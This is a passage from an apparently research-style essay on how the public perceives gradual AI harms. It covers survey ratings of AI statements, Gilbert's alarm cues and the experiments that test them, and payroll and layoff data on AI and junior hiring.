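| threatens my professional future | -18 | -28 | 15 | -13 |
| controls what messages we receive | 52 | 65 | 56 | 65 |
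| controls what and how we learn | 33 | 45 | 38 | 26 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | -24 | 57 | 44 |
| occupies leadership positions in working life | -3 | 2 | 41 | 45 |
| destroys humanity | -20 | -76 | 42 | 31 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 13 | 25 | 35 | 19 |

The public rated most of these statements as riskier than average, but still some way below the three highest-rated risks, which were criminal misuse (68), surveillance of private life (67) and AI that determines warfare (66). People rated the loss of many jobs as much more likely and riskier than a threat to their own careers. Some of that gap may be because the respondents' median age was 51 and more than a fifth of them were retired.

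Experts saw less risk in AI overall than the public did, but the two groups rated the destruction of many jobs as about equally risky. They disagreed about whether it would be bad, with the public giving it an overall value of -34 and the experts a roughly neutral 3. The experts also rated it as somewhat useful. Unlike the experts in the 1970s surveys, these experts had no death tolls to rely on, and the disagreement came from how the two groups weighed benefits. Experts gave risk less weight in their overall judgments than the public did.

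Across the 71 statements, perceived risk and perceived benefit together explained 96.5 percent of the variance in the public's overall judgments, and benefit was the stronger predictor. The classic nine characteristics do not include benefit. This omission is serious for job loss, because people who expect cheaper services or less tedious work may object to job loss less than others who see the same risk.

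These surveys cannot place any statement on the dread and unknown dimensions, because nobody rated how dreaded, new, delayed or controllable the developments are. Dread scores inferred from risk scores can be badly wrong. Although perceived risk correlated .82 with the main component in the Basel data, phishing and generative AI had similar dread scores and very different risk scores in the Italian survey.

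Another reason for caution is that the risk question did not measure how terrible an outcome would be. People rated "destroys humanity" as less risky than the loss of many jobs, although nothing could be more catastrophic or fatal. They may have rated it lower because they thought it unlikely, even though likelihood had no significant relation to risk across the whole list.

Brauner and colleagues also asked participants how harmful each development would be for society, but dropped these ratings because they correlated .93 with ratings of personal risk. This suggests that participants did not separate danger to themselves from danger to society, which would help explain why a sample with many pensioners rated the loss of many jobs as personally risky.

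The statements don't specify pace either, and the ten-year horizon sets only an end date. "Destroys many jobs" could mean a wave of layoffs in one year or a decade of reduced hiring, and respondents had no way to indicate which they meant.

When the survey's participants chose a single priority for governing AI, 45 percent picked human control and supervision, and 13 percent picked transparency, the next most popular choice. Control seems to matter a great deal to people when they think about AI, but wanting more control over AI in general is different from rating a particular harm as uncontrollable.

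### How much the sample matters

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) gave the same 71 statements to 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. On average, the Chinese participants rated the developments as less risky than the German participants did (4 against 18), more useful (22 against 7) and much better overall (20 against -12).

The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and only about a dozen people per country rated each statement, which makes some gaps between countries look large. Participants from Germany thought it likely that AI will decide on hiring and dismissals (53), while those from China thought it unlikely (-38), but replacing a few people in either group could have changed these numbers a lot.

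The German participants in this small survey had an average risk score of 18, about half the 35 in the representative German sample. Their median age was 25, compared with 51 in the larger survey, where older people tended to see more risk in AI. The two German samples differed by about as much as the German and Chinese participants in the small survey, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference between the countries is due to nationality. The same problem would affect any survey that used students or online volunteers to place AI on the dread and unknown dimensions.

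### Ratings on other scales

Some researchers use the method of the psychometric paradigm but choose other characteristics. For *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) surveyed 923 people in German-speaking Switzerland in March 2025. Participants rated 17 tasks from 0 to 100 on how objective each task is, how risky errors would be, and how far AI should do it instead of a human.

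Participants wanted the least AI in court judgments (22) and the most in searching for information (67), and they generally wanted less AI where errors seemed riskier. But their preferences did not depend on risk alone. They wanted far more AI in programming software (62) than in selecting a job candidate (26), although the two had almost the same risk score (52 and 53).

The question about errors fits gradual harms poorly because it misses the harm that comes from AI working well. A wrong diagnosis or an unjust verdict is a failure of the system, but job loss from AI grows as the systems get better at the work. People may also hand over more of their decisions to an AI system because it rarely makes mistakes.

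Gabbiadini (2024) mapped perceptions of AI on social risk and social value, and found that the two were opposed. Neither axis is dread or unknown, so the positions cannot be transferred to the 1987 map.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on qualities such as probability and severity. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

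Their definition of catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. That wording would be useful in a survey of the public because, under it, a harm can count as catastrophic without killing anyone. However, the experts estimated what AI will do, so their answers cannot show how much the public dreads it.

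### Why a rating of AI cannot stand in for its consequences

Job loss, epistemic decline and loss of agency might fall where generative AI did in the Italian ratings. Past ratings of nuclear power give some reason to think so, since narrower hazards such as uranium mining and reactor accidents scored much like nuclear power as a whole.

In the German data, by contrast, the public's risk scores for AI varied widely by development, from -23 for AI that is humorous to 68 for AI that criminals misuse. Even among the developments that people rated as negative overall, scores ranged from -11, for AI that creates valuable works of art, to 68. Many effects of AI have little in common beyond the technology behind them, whereas the uses of nuclear power share radiation and the threat of an accident.

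The individual characteristics also change when the item changes:

- **Voluntariness.** Someone can choose whether to open a chatbot, so generative AI may seem fairly voluntary. A person whose employer stops hiring has made no such choice.
- **Newness.** AI is new, but unemployment and propaganda are old and familiar. A harm that arrives through AI could score much lower on the unknown dimension than AI itself.
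- **Benefit.** People who find a technology useful tend to see it as less risky. In the German survey, perceived risk and benefit correlated -.52 across the statements. Liking ChatGPT could therefore lower its risk rating, but would do much less for an item about losing work.

People also mean different things by "AI". Brauner and colleagues cite a British study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal in which only about half the respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter thought of it mainly as robots. Respondents felt powerless over AI's development, which they saw as driven by governments and companies. People who rate AI as uncontrollable could therefore fear disobedient machines or feel they have no say in what companies build, and these different harms call for different policies.

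A meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues found that familiarity and trust lower the perceived risk of AI built for specific tasks. As people use AI more, they may therefore rate it as less risky while its slower effects continue to build up. A survey that tracked only "AI" would miss any growing harm from those effects.

### The missing ratings

No published study appears to have asked people to rate job loss, epistemic decline or loss of agency from AI on the dread and unknown characteristics. The ratings of the German statements come closest, but they cover only perceived risk and not the characteristics behind it.

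Language models could fill part of the gap. Hussain and colleagues predicted the perceived risk of words from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning. The best single set, built from the words that people associate with each other, explained about 75 percent of the variance in perceived risk. Combined with an embedding built from ordinary text, it explained 79 percent, close to the 82 percent explained by the nine characteristics. In principle, a researcher could estimate how risky people find a phrase that nobody has rated. But the Basel items were mostly single words, so it is unclear how well this would work for a phrase such as "fewer junior jobs each year because of AI". The predictions were also of perceived risk, not of position on the two dimensions.

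For now, the three harms can only be placed by reasoning from their characteristics, not by measurement. This reasoning is more reliable for the unknown dimension than for dread. A description of a harm often makes clear whether it is new, delayed or hard to observe, but how much people dread it depends on their feelings. High unfamiliarity does not always mean high dread, since generative AI seemed very unfamiliar in the Italian ratings but aroused only average dread.

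## Abrupt, intentional, immoral and immediate: the cues that alarm people

The dread and unknown dimensions come from people's ratings of many hazards, but another account of public alarm began with a comparison of terrorism and global warming. In July 2006 the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert published an essay in the *Los Angeles Times*, which he reprinted on his blog as *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*. An editor had asked him why people were not more worried about global warming. Gilbert thought global warming was the more likely disaster, yet the US government was spending billions of dollars on preventing terrorism and almost nothing on preventing global warming.

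His answer was that human brains evolved to respond to threats with four features, which terrorism has and global warming lacks. These are the alarm cues:

- **Intentional.** People pay close attention to what others want and plan, so a threat that someone intends worries them more than an accident. Gilbert's example is anthrax, which killed almost nobody in a typical year but caused more worry than influenza, which killed at least 250,000 people.
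- **Immoral.** Insult and disgust move people to act. Every society has moral rules about food and sex, but none has a moral rule about the chemistry of the atmosphere.
- **Immediate.** People duck a baseball within milliseconds. The ability to plan for distant dangers is much newer in evolutionary terms, and Gilbert thinks it works less reliably.
- **Abrupt.** People overlook or put up with changes that happen slowly. Gilbert thought that residents of Los Angeles would have revolted if decades of growth in traffic had arrived in one day.

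The labels changed as Gilbert repeated the argument. In a 2007 talk, according to notes by the writer Ethan Zuckerman, Gilbert shortened the list to PAIN, for personal, abrupt, immoral and now. In an NPR interview during the 2019 climate talks in Madrid, the labels were intention, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. "Personal" is the least clear label, because it could mean that a threat comes from a person or that it affects the listener personally. Gilbert's essay is about threats that come from a person, so "intentional" is the better word.

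Gilbert wrote an essay, not a study, and supported it with examples and imagined cases. Terrorism and global warming also differ in ways he left out, such as how dramatic they look on film, how much they cost to prevent and who pays. With only two hazards to compare, any of these differences would explain the gap in public concern as well as the four cues do. His evolutionary story may explain why brains would work this way, but it is not evidence that they do. To test a cue, a researcher has to vary it while keeping the harm the same.

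### Abrupt: deaths at once and deaths over years

Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) note in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* that people react much more strongly to an event that kills 100 people at once than to a hazard that kills ten people a year for ten years. They argue that this stronger fear, which other researchers often call a bias, is reasonable because sudden deaths reduce a population by more over time.

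Their simplest example has 40 people, with ten in each of four age groups: children, young adults, older adults and the elderly. At each step, everyone moves up a group, the elderly die and each young adult has one child. If five young adults die at once, there are also five fewer children at the next step. If the same five deaths come one per step, the population takes six steps to fall as far.

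| Population after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five deaths at once | 35 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One death per step | 39 | 37 | 35 | 33 | 31 | 30 |

The differences between the two rows add up to 20, the number of extra people-years lost to sudden deaths. Bodemer and colleagues then ran more detailed simulations. In one set, the sudden event killed half of one age group in a population of 160, and the slow hazard killed the same number over ten years. The sudden event usually caused a greater loss of people-years, especially when the victims were children or young adults. When the victims were older, the difference was smaller, shrank over time and sometimes reversed. In a simulation of the US population of 2010, sudden deaths caused a greater loss whichever age group the victims came from.

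These simulations track population size, so they cannot show how people react, but they offer a reason why fearing sudden deaths more might be sensible. That reason applies only partly to harms that kill nobody, because much of the extra loss comes from the children the victims would have had.

Bodemer and colleagues cite research on the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that people do react more strongly. Many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks, and fatal road crashes increased. But the attacks had all four alarm cues, so this research cannot isolate the effect of abruptness.

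### The number of deaths

Abrupt disasters are often also large, and Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, tested how the death toll affects fear. They asked people to imagine that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and to rate their fear from 0 to 10. Each participant saw only one death toll. Among 83 students in Spain, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but practically the same for 100 and 1,000 deaths (a difference of -0.04).

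The same pattern appeared in six more experiments with participants from several countries. The participants did understand that 1,000 is much more than 100. They rated it as a larger number and said that losing 1,000 euros would upset them more than losing 100.

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people are especially afraid of threats that could kill everyone they know. In one experiment, the median participant had a social circle of 77 people and needed 100 deaths to feel the greatest fear. However, the size of a participant's circle barely predicted the number of deaths they chose (a correlation of .11, not statistically significant). Two of the experiments also had only 30 participants each, or about ten per death toll, which is too few to rule out a modest difference between 100 and 1,000 deaths. The repetition of the result across experiments is better evidence than any single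 experiment.

All the deaths in these scenarios happened within a week, so the experiments varied the size of the disaster but not its speed. They suggest that a sudden harm does not become much more frightening once the number of people it would kill exceeds the number a person knows.

### Gradual wrongdoing and a failed replication

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, compared slow and sudden change more directly. They showed 76 people photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money was in it, and asked them to accept or reject each estimate. To accept one, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent. They earned 4 percent of any estimate they accepted. The computer checked one decision in ten at random and fined participants $5 for accepting an estimate that was too far off.

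The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. From the eleventh round on, both groups saw identical estimates. Participants accepted 52 percent of the inflated estimates after the gradual rise and 24 percent after the sudden jump.

A second study, with 74 people, tested whether participants believed the inflated figures. After twelve rounds, they made their own estimates and earned money for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, against $10.23 in the other group, so their beliefs about how much was in the jar had shifted partway toward the inflated figures.

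This result is not reliable evidence for the abrupt cue. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, that a direct replication he took part in did not confirm the result of one of the studies, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper, and Bazerman has never had the raw data. The difference between 52 and 24 percent should therefore not be used in predictions about gradual harms.

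*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) cites a 2015 study by Welsh and colleagues, which suggested that people find it easier to excuse their own misconduct when it grows gradually. Excusing one's own misconduct is different from watching a harm that someone else causes.

### Whether people notice slow change

Gilbert claims both that people fail to notice slow change and that they put up with slow change they do notice. His example of the first is a refrigerator's hum, which he says nobody would notice rising in pitch over several weeks. His example of the second is Los Angeles traffic, which he says residents grumbled about but tolerated. Evidence on one claim does not settle the other, because a public can notice a harm and still do nothing about it.

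*Existing evidence of conceptual differences in research on climate change perceptions*, a review of research on small farmers, suggests that people may miss slow changes such as thawing permafrost because they cannot see them as they happen and more striking events draw their attention away. People can also misjudge where a trend is going even when they notice it. According to system dynamics studies cited in *Tipping points ahead?*, laypeople tend to underestimate how greenhouse gases accumulate and how feedback loops speed up warming. Researchers have associated this static view of the climate with a lower sense of urgency.

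However, field surveys often find that people do notice slow changes in their local climate. *Awareness of Environmental Change, Climate Variability*, a survey of two urban areas in southern Ghana, found that 79.5 percent of respondents thought temperatures had been rising. Many also named particular years as extremely hot, and in one of the two areas 51.1 percent named 1983. Some respondents may therefore remember the slow trend partly through a few bad years. If so, a trend is easier to notice when it includes memorable events.

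*On people's perceptions of climate change and its impacts*, a 2025 study, compared people's perceptions with weather records at three altitudes. In the middle zone, where the records showed a clear decline in winter cold, most people had noticed it. In the lowlands, where the records showed no clear trend, almost equal shares of people reported more cold, less cold and no change. In the highlands, perceptions partly contradicted the records, although some of the data were missing. People seem to have been most accurate where the trend was strongest.

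It can be hard to judge whether people's perceptions are correct. For *Perceptions of environmental changes among a climate-vulnerable population from Bangladesh*, researchers asked villagers about the past 20 years. Temperatures in the region rose slightly between 1951 and 2020, but fell slightly between 2001 and 2020 because the decade from 2001 was unusually hot. A villager who reported warming over the past 20 years would therefore be wrong, even though the region had warmed since 1951.

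These surveys contradict the strong claim that slow change goes unnoticed, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because people who have heard about climate change may report what they have heard instead of what they have felt. Many respondents in such surveys also depend on the weather for their living, so they have more reason to watch it than most people have to watch other slow changes. None of these results shows that people who notice a slow change are alarmed by it, so Gilbert's claim that people get used to slow changes could still be true.

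### Intentional: the same harm, done on purpose

The evidence for the intentional cue is much better. *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) found in a series of studies that people judge a harm to be worse if someone intended it, even if the harm itself is identical. In one of these studies, described in Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Participants thought the employees suffered more harm when he had made the bad investment on purpose than when he had made a mistake, although they lost the same amount of money.

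The effect appeared in estimates of financial damage as well as in ratings of harm, and it persisted when the researchers paid participants for accuracy. Ames and Fiske argue that people who want to blame someone see the damage as larger, which justifies the blame.

In a statement published with the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, Ames and Fiske suggest that this may lead governments to spend too much on murder and terrorism and too little on global warming and malnutrition. Their argument is close to Gilbert's but better supported, because the experiments kept the harm constant. But the participants were judging damage, not dividing a budget, so the claim about government spending is still a guess.

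*The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, a 2024 experiment, also tested good intentions. About 330 Black and White participants judged an act of cultural appropriation by someone whose intentions were bad, good or not stated. Perceived harm averaged 4.49 for bad intentions, 2.99 for unstated intentions and 2.32 for good ones. The effect of intention differed between Black and White participants, and the subject is far from technological risk, but the result suggests that people may judge a harm less severely when they believe the person responsible meant well than when they know nothing about the motive.

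A harm may also seem worse merely because humans caused it, even unintentionally. In *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) ran four experiments and found that people judged the same outcome, such as a number of dead birds, more negatively if humans rather than nature had caused it. One of the human causes was an oil spill, which is usually an accident. Participants also evaluated nuclear power more negatively than solar power when given identical information about their risks. Siegrist and Sütterlin's explanation is that people's existing feelings about a hazard affect how they interpret new information.

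This result is awkward for Gilbert's essay because humans cause global warming, so on this evidence it should upset people more than a natural disaster of the same size. Gilbert could reply that people don't experience the weather as something that other people do to them. The cue would then depend on whether people can see a human cause, not just on whether there is one. The same distinction matters for AI harms, where responsibility is spread across developers, employers and users. Experimenters have varied who or what causes a job loss or makes a decision.

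### Immoral: disapproval raises estimates of danger

The best experiments on the immoral cue are about parents who leave their children alone. In *No Child Left Alone* (2016), Ashley Thomas, Kyle Stanford and Barbara Sarnecka report six studies in which people read about a child whose mother was away and estimated how much danger the child was in. The researchers varied the reason for her absence, such as an accident, work or meeting a lover. The less acceptable people found the reason, the more danger they thought the child was in.

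In UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016), people rated the danger to a child left alone an average of 6.99 on a ten-point scale, and saw considerable risk whatever the reason for the mother's absence. They saw more risk if she had left on purpose. If anything, an accidental absence should be more dangerous, because a mother who planned to leave could have prepared the child.

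Thomas and her colleagues then tested whether people were using the danger scale to express disapproval because they had no other way to do so. They asked some participants directly whether the mother had done something wrong, expecting this to lower their estimates of danger, but the estimates rose further. This makes it less likely that participants were only expressing disapproval, because they had already had a chance to condemn the mother.

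Econlib (2016), an economics website, explains the results with an idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Most people don't know how likely a child left alone is to come to harm, so they answer the easier question of whether the parent behaved badly and treat the answer as an estimate of risk. If this is right, moral judgment should affect perceived risk most when people know least about the actual risk, as with most gradual AI harms, which have no agreed measure.

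One objection is that the reason for an absence may reveal something about the parent. Someone might infer that a mother who leaves to meet a lover is careless in general, and a careless mother's child might really be in more danger. Scientific American reports Thomas's observation that parents in Norway often leave infants in strollers outside cafés and that people there see nothing wrong with it. Whether an act counts as immoral depends on local norms, so the same harm could alarm people in one country and not in another.

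The finding is not limited to parents. *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure* (O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues, 2023) found that moral judgments also affect how risky people think exposure to the coronavirus is.

Also, *On the Highway to Hell* (Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro, 2023) found that people expect someone who commits an immoral act to be more likely to behave immorally in future. This resembles the signal potential of a mishap, which is the degree to which it suggests that more mishaps will follow. If a harm has no wrongdoer, there is no one whose future behaviour people can worry about.

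### Immediate: harm now and harm later

The evidence on immediacy is more mixed. Psychological distance is the sense that something is far away in time, place or likelihood. If Gilbert is right, making a distant threat feel closer should alarm people more. Critics reply that many people already see climate change as close, and that making it feel closer does not reliably lead them to do more about it.

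Gilbert said in the radio interview that farmers with ruined crops and people in regions with extreme weather are angry about climate change because it already affects them. This fits his theory, but these people also know more about the damage and have more money at stake.

Hot weather provides a partial test, because it brings a slow problem into people's daily lives. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* compared the number of record-breaking hot days with survey answers about the weather in 2022. Across 1,605 responses, each extra record day was associated with a daytime heat rating about 0.008 points higher on a five-point scale, or less than a tenth of a point for ten such days. The record days had no significant effect on belief in climate change.

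This does not refute Gilbert, because someone who already believes in climate change can still become more worried about it. But it makes it less likely that a vivid event will automatically increase concern about a slow harm, because people also have to connect the two.

### How the cues match the rating scales

The psychometric paradigm and Gilbert's essay are both attempts to explain why some risks alarm people more than others, but only some of Gilbert's cues have a matching scale in the original surveys.

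| Alarm cue | Nearest characteristic | Dimension | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Chronic or catastrophic | Dread | The scale is about how many people die at once, not how fast conditions change |
| Intentional | Involuntary | Dread | The scale is about the victim's choice, not the aims of whoever causes the harm |
| Immoral | Inequitable | Dread | A harm can be wrong even if everyone bears it equally |
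| Immediate | Immediate or delayed effects | Unknown | The dimension puts delay at its high end, but Gilbert expects delay to reduce alarm |

Of the four cues, abruptness comes closest to matching a dread characteristic, catastrophic potential, but the match is loose. A car crash is abrupt but kills few people, so it scores low on catastrophic potential. A rise in sea level could destroy a city and so seem catastrophic, even though it is slow. A gradual harm could score high if people think of its total effect, and low if they think of it as arriving one case at a time.

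The characteristic closest to intention is whether people face the risk voluntarily. Someone struck by lightning did not choose the risk, but nobody intended it. Food preservatives scored as fairly involuntary in Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, yet few people think food companies add them to cause harm. Involuntariness also contributed more to the unknown component than to the dread component in that survey, so a high involuntariness rating may not raise a hazard's dread score by much.

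The characteristic closest to immorality is inequity, meaning that some people bear the risk while others get the benefits. Unfairness is one kind of wrong, but the disapproval in the studies of parents had nothing to do with unequal shares of risk.

Other researchers have addressed these gaps. The risk consultant Peter Sandman summed up public reactions as "Risk = Hazard + Outrage", where outrage covers everything that upsets people apart from the expected damage. In 2001 he and Vincent Covello published a list of factors that make a risk less acceptable, including whether it is ethically objectionable and whether human action or nature causes it, as well as familiar characteristics such as voluntariness and dread. This list comes closer than the original nine characteristics to covering the intentional cue, although "human action" includes accidents. McDaniels and colleagues had already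 added questions about ethics to their survey of ecological risks.

### The conflict over delay

Gilbert expects people to worry less about delayed harms. On the 1987 map, delay moves a hazard higher on the unknown dimension, which is only weakly related to the demand for regulation, so delay alone should make little difference to that demand. Covello and Sandman disagree with both. They list delayed effects as less acceptable to people than immediate ones.

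Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "delayed". Gilbert writes about dangers that have not started yet, such as a flood decades from now, which people can put off thinking about because nothing is happening to them today. The survey question is about how long the effects take to appear once someone faces the risk. A person who has breathed in asbestos or lived beside leaking waste faces the danger now but will not know for years whether it has done any damage. That uncertainty could be frightening in a way that a future flood is not.

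Risk ratings do not support the idea that delay always calms people. Radioactive waste does most of its damage slowly and could harm people who are not yet born, yet it scores high on both dread and unknown risk in the 1987 map. Gregory and Mendelsohn's reanalysis also found that a threat to future generations, the most distant harm in time, was the strongest predictor of perceived risk.

But they don't prove that delay has no effect either. The dreaded qualities of radioactive waste may outweigh any calming effect of delay. A proper test would describe the same harm with different delays and ask people about worry and regulation. If it also specified whether people's exposure has already started, it could separate the two meanings of delay.

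The distinction matters for gradual AI harms because some of their effects may already be under way but become noticeable only later. Survey questions about such harms should specify which kind of delay is meant. Otherwise, two respondents could give the same rating for different reasons.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The clearest disagreements are about hazards that have strong scores on one account and weak cues on the other, or the reverse.

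| Hazard | Prediction from the four cues | Prediction from dread and unknown ratings | What surveys found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive waste | Little alarm, because the harm is slow and distant and nobody intends it | Strong alarm, because it is uncontrollable and involuntary | High dread |
| Phishing and identity theft | Strong alarm, because criminals do it on purpose | Moderate alarm, because dread is close to the middle of the scale | Very high perceived risk |

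The ratings explain alarm about radioactive waste better than Gilbert's cues do, although he could argue that people see it as immoral for companies and governments to impose the risk on others. But he gives no rule for deciding whether a hazard has a particular cue, so a defender can find one whenever people turn out to be alarmed. With a rating scale, researchers at least have to ask people before knowing the result.

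The cues fit perceptions of digital crime better. In the Italian survey, people rated phishing as much riskier than generative AI, although the two had similar dread scores. The wording of the descriptions probably accounts for some of that gap. Criminal intent could explain much of the rest, because the four hazards with the highest perceived risk were all criminal activities. The German risk ratings fit this explanation too, because the three AI developments that people rated as riskiest all involve someone using the technology against other people. None of these surveys was designed to test the effect of intention, so this evidence is only suggestive.

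For ranking a broad list of hazards, the ratings have much stronger support, both from decades of repeated surveys and from the Basel Risk Norms. Nobody in the experiments above varied all four cues together, so it is unclear how they combine or whether a harm needs one of them or several. The evidence for the separate cues is also uneven:

- **Intentional and immoral.** Several experiments support each cue, and they show cause and effect, because the harm stayed the same while the motive changed.
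- **Abrupt.** Disasters that kill many people at once cause more fear than smaller ones, up to a point. But the main experiment on gradual change failed to replicate, and field surveys suggest that people often notice slow changes.
- **Immediate.** The results are mixed, and people dread some hazards with very delayed effects.

Rating studies are broader, but experiments on intention and morality better show what would happen if public understanding of a harm changed. A rating study can establish that people dread mass layoffs more than a slow decline in hiring, but not whether learning that a company planned the decline would alarm them more. In her 2019 speech to the United Nations, Thunberg tried to change the moral meaning of a slow harm by accusing older generations of betraying younger ones. Gilbert called the speech effective in the radio interview, citing the fact that people were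 still discussing what a 16-year-old had said.

Questions about whether anyone meant to cause the harm and whether anyone did something wrong would fill the largest gap in the standard scales for a survey of gradual AI harms. The two questions should be separate because people may believe that a company never intended to put junior staff out of work and still think it was wrong not to care.

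## Job loss

AI can reduce employment through a single event or a gradual trend, and people would probably rate the two differently. In the first case, a company announces layoffs on a particular day and names AI as the reason. In the second, employers advertise fewer junior posts each year without dismissing anyone. Laid-off workers know what happened and when, but a graduate who sends out eighty applications and hears nothing cannot tell whether AI now does the work, better candidates applied, or the posts never existed.

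### Fewer young people hired

The best evidence on the trend form comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

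They found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. The exception is people aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure of the August 2026 update comes from dividing one result by the other:

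0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with other occupations. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. About half of the gap comes from growth in other occupations, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 percent, so the figure does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job.

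The gap comes from hiring, not dismissals. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups, which removes another sign that people might have noticed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the shortfall in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, drops from 18 points to 9. This adjustment may remove the effect of another cause, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, but it may also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI seems to be best at knowledge that people learn through formal education. Government survey data show a gap of only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes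 zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data for a similar period.

Exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic, so some of their later decline was a return to normal. But the boom accounts for only 13 of the roughly 30 points their relative position has fallen since mid-2020.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home has made junior staff less attractive to employers, and that researchers have mistaken part of this effect for an effect of AI. Supervising a novice takes up a senior colleague's time, and it may take more when the two rarely share an office. The effects of remote work and AI would be easy to confuse because many of the same office jobs are exposed to both, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two exposures across occupations.

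Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to remote work and exposure to AI each predicted a relative fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires in occupations two standard deviations more exposed. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. By 2025, about one in 20 new hires for financial analyst roles had switched from junior to senior, relative to construction carpenters, who can work from home far less easily.

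The timing also supports their case, because junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release (Forked Lightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*). The economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026).

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work to their analysis, the shortfall among young workers shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect that the datasets explain the disagreement, since they use payroll records while Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and job advertisements. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large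 effects of AI on the labour market.

The fall in junior hiring is better established than its cause. The cause matters for perceived risk because one possibility is remote work, which people are unlikely to dread. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that the average worker would give up about 8 percent of their pay for the option to work remotely. If remote work is the main cause, young people are losing opportunities to something many workers value, and the trend is only partly an AI harm.

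### Layoffs that name AI

Companies are also naming AI in layoff announcements more often. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts in the United States, found that employers blamed AI for 14,029 cuts in June 2026, 31 percent of that month's total. The news site Forkast reported a count of about 101,700 for the first half of the year. For the first eleven months of 2025, the consultancy Oxford Economics put the number at roughly 55,000, or 4.5 percent of layoffs, according to the management website People Managing People. If the two counts use similar definitions, the number nearly doubled in about half the time.

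These counts depend on the reasons employers choose to give for layoffs. In a December 2025 survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, 59 percent said they emphasise AI in layoff announcements because it is better received than admitting to financial trouble, and only 9 percent said AI had fully replaced any roles. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) reports that some companies are cutting jobs despite the lack of gains. Allwork.Space's *Yale Report* (2026) covers an analysis that calls blaming AI for layoffs "AI-washing" and traces many of the cuts to policy and economic strain.

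Attributing a layoff to AI can also be accurate but misleading. A University of Sydney (2026) commentary distinguishes layoffs that happen because AI does the work from layoffs that pay for AI. Its example is Meta, which reportedly planned in March 2026 to lay off as much as a fifth of its staff while committing $600 billion to data centres and AI researchers. Workers laid off under such a plan would lose their jobs because of spending on AI, even though AI had not taken over their work.

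Some employers may instead leave AI out when they explain layoffs. In a survey of 1,000 Americans who had been through a layoff in the past two years, 53 percent believed that AI had played a role, but only 22 percent said their employer had confirmed it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026). A CV-writing company ran the survey, and workers can be wrong about why they lost a job, so the 53 percent figure measures suspicion rather than AI's effect.

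NYSSCPA's *The Majority of Employees See 'AI Layoffs' As an Excuse* reports a Harris Poll in which nearly 70 percent of employees said that companies often use "AI layoffs" as an excuse for cutting costs, and 76 percent thought better management could have prevented most recent layoffs. So people may not blame AI for layoffs even when the announcement names it.

### Rating the two forms

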